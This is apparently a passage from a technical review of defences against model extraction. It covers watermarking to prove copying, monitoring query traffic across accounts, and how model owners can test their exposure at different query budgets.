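### Watermarks that help prove copying

A watermark can help an owner prove that a model was copied, but it does not prevent copying. The owner trains the target to give a chosen label to certain inputs, and later submits those inputs to a suspected copy. If the suspected copy gives the chosen label much more often than an independent model would, it was probably trained on the target's answers.

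*DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why many watermarks disappear during copying. If a watermark's special inputs are abstract pictures or contain artificial patterns, the target processes them with different parts of its network from those it uses for the task. A copy can then match the target on queries resembling the task's inputs without learning this separate behaviour. DeepTracer therefore makes each special input by shrinking images from four of the task's classes and combining them into one picture.

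On a clothing classifier, this lowered the target's accuracy by 0.06 points, while an earlier method that also tried to tie the watermark to the task lowered it by 5.17. Yang and colleagues chose the special inputs most likely to survive copying by making a trial copy of the target with general photographs from Tiny ImageNet. An owner concerned about on-task attacks could use on-task images for the trial copy instead.

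Evidence of copying is less reliable for language models. Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of hidden signal in a model's answers and found that the signals often did not survive in the copy. One detector produced very strong evidence against a copy trained on marked answers, but equally strong evidence against one trained on unmarked answers. A method without hidden signals compared models' answers to 508 questions. It gave its highest score to a model that was not copied from the target but belonged to the same developer's model family. An owner who relied on either result could accuse the wrong company.

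### Monitoring across accounts

PRADA, HODA and D-ADD test each account separately, so they may miss a campaign that uses many accounts. Schwarzer and colleagues compared PRADA with FlowGuard, which scores each query by how likely it would be among normal inputs. PRADA caught 83% to 84% of attack queries when they came from one account but none when they came from 100 accounts, because no account had sent enough queries for the test. FlowGuard caught 96.5% to 100% in both cases but also flagged 17% of honest queries. Schwarzer and colleagues ran each test once, with 200 artificial images as the attack. They did not test real on-task images, which a statistical model of normal inputs should rate as likely.

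The owner can also combine traffic from many accounts and look for changes in the total. Liu, Guo and Dong found that their detector also worked on mixed traffic from several users, but it later failed on natural prompts, and that limitation applies here too. Combining traffic gives the owner more queries to examine, but on-task queries still look just as normal. Some customers may also not accept having their queries analysed together with those of others.

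### How an owner should test exposure

An owner who tested the proof-of-work defence only with ImageNet photographs would conclude that copying the digit classifier takes hours, but an attacker with on-task images needs little more than a minute. Tests without a defence can mislead in the same way. In *StolenLoRA*, a target sometimes looked almost impossible to copy when tested with general photographs, but generated on-task images produced a far better copy. Off-task data occasionally produces the better copy, so an owner should test both kinds.

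The on-task data should come from at least two sources. Held-out images from the owner's collection represent roughly the worst case, and images an outsider could find or generate represent a more likely case. For a language model, the owner can write prompts for the skill that matters most and measure how much the copy improves on its starting model.

A defence may work at one query budget and fail at another, so the owner needs to test it at several. For an image classifier, budgets equal to 1%, 10% and 100% of the training set size would cover the range of most published experiments. At each budget, the owner should start the copy from a strong current pretrained model and measure both relative accuracy and agreement. Training the same model on the same inputs with human labels would show how much the target's answers contributed.

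The owner should run these tests with the defences switched on and measure their effect on honest users at the same time. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) recommends reporting how often a defence keeps copies below a set level of accuracy or agreement, how much it reduces normal performance, and whether it still works against attackers who know about it. The honest queries should include unusual but legitimate ones, such as the repeated photographs of one road sign. Four batches are far too few to measure the false-alarm rate. If a detector raises no alarm on 300 independent honest batches, the owner can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

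The owner can then compare the query budgets with the number of queries real customers send. If an on-task copy comes close to the target with fewer queries than an ordinary customer sends in a month, a monthly limit low enough to prevent copying would also block some of that customer's queries.
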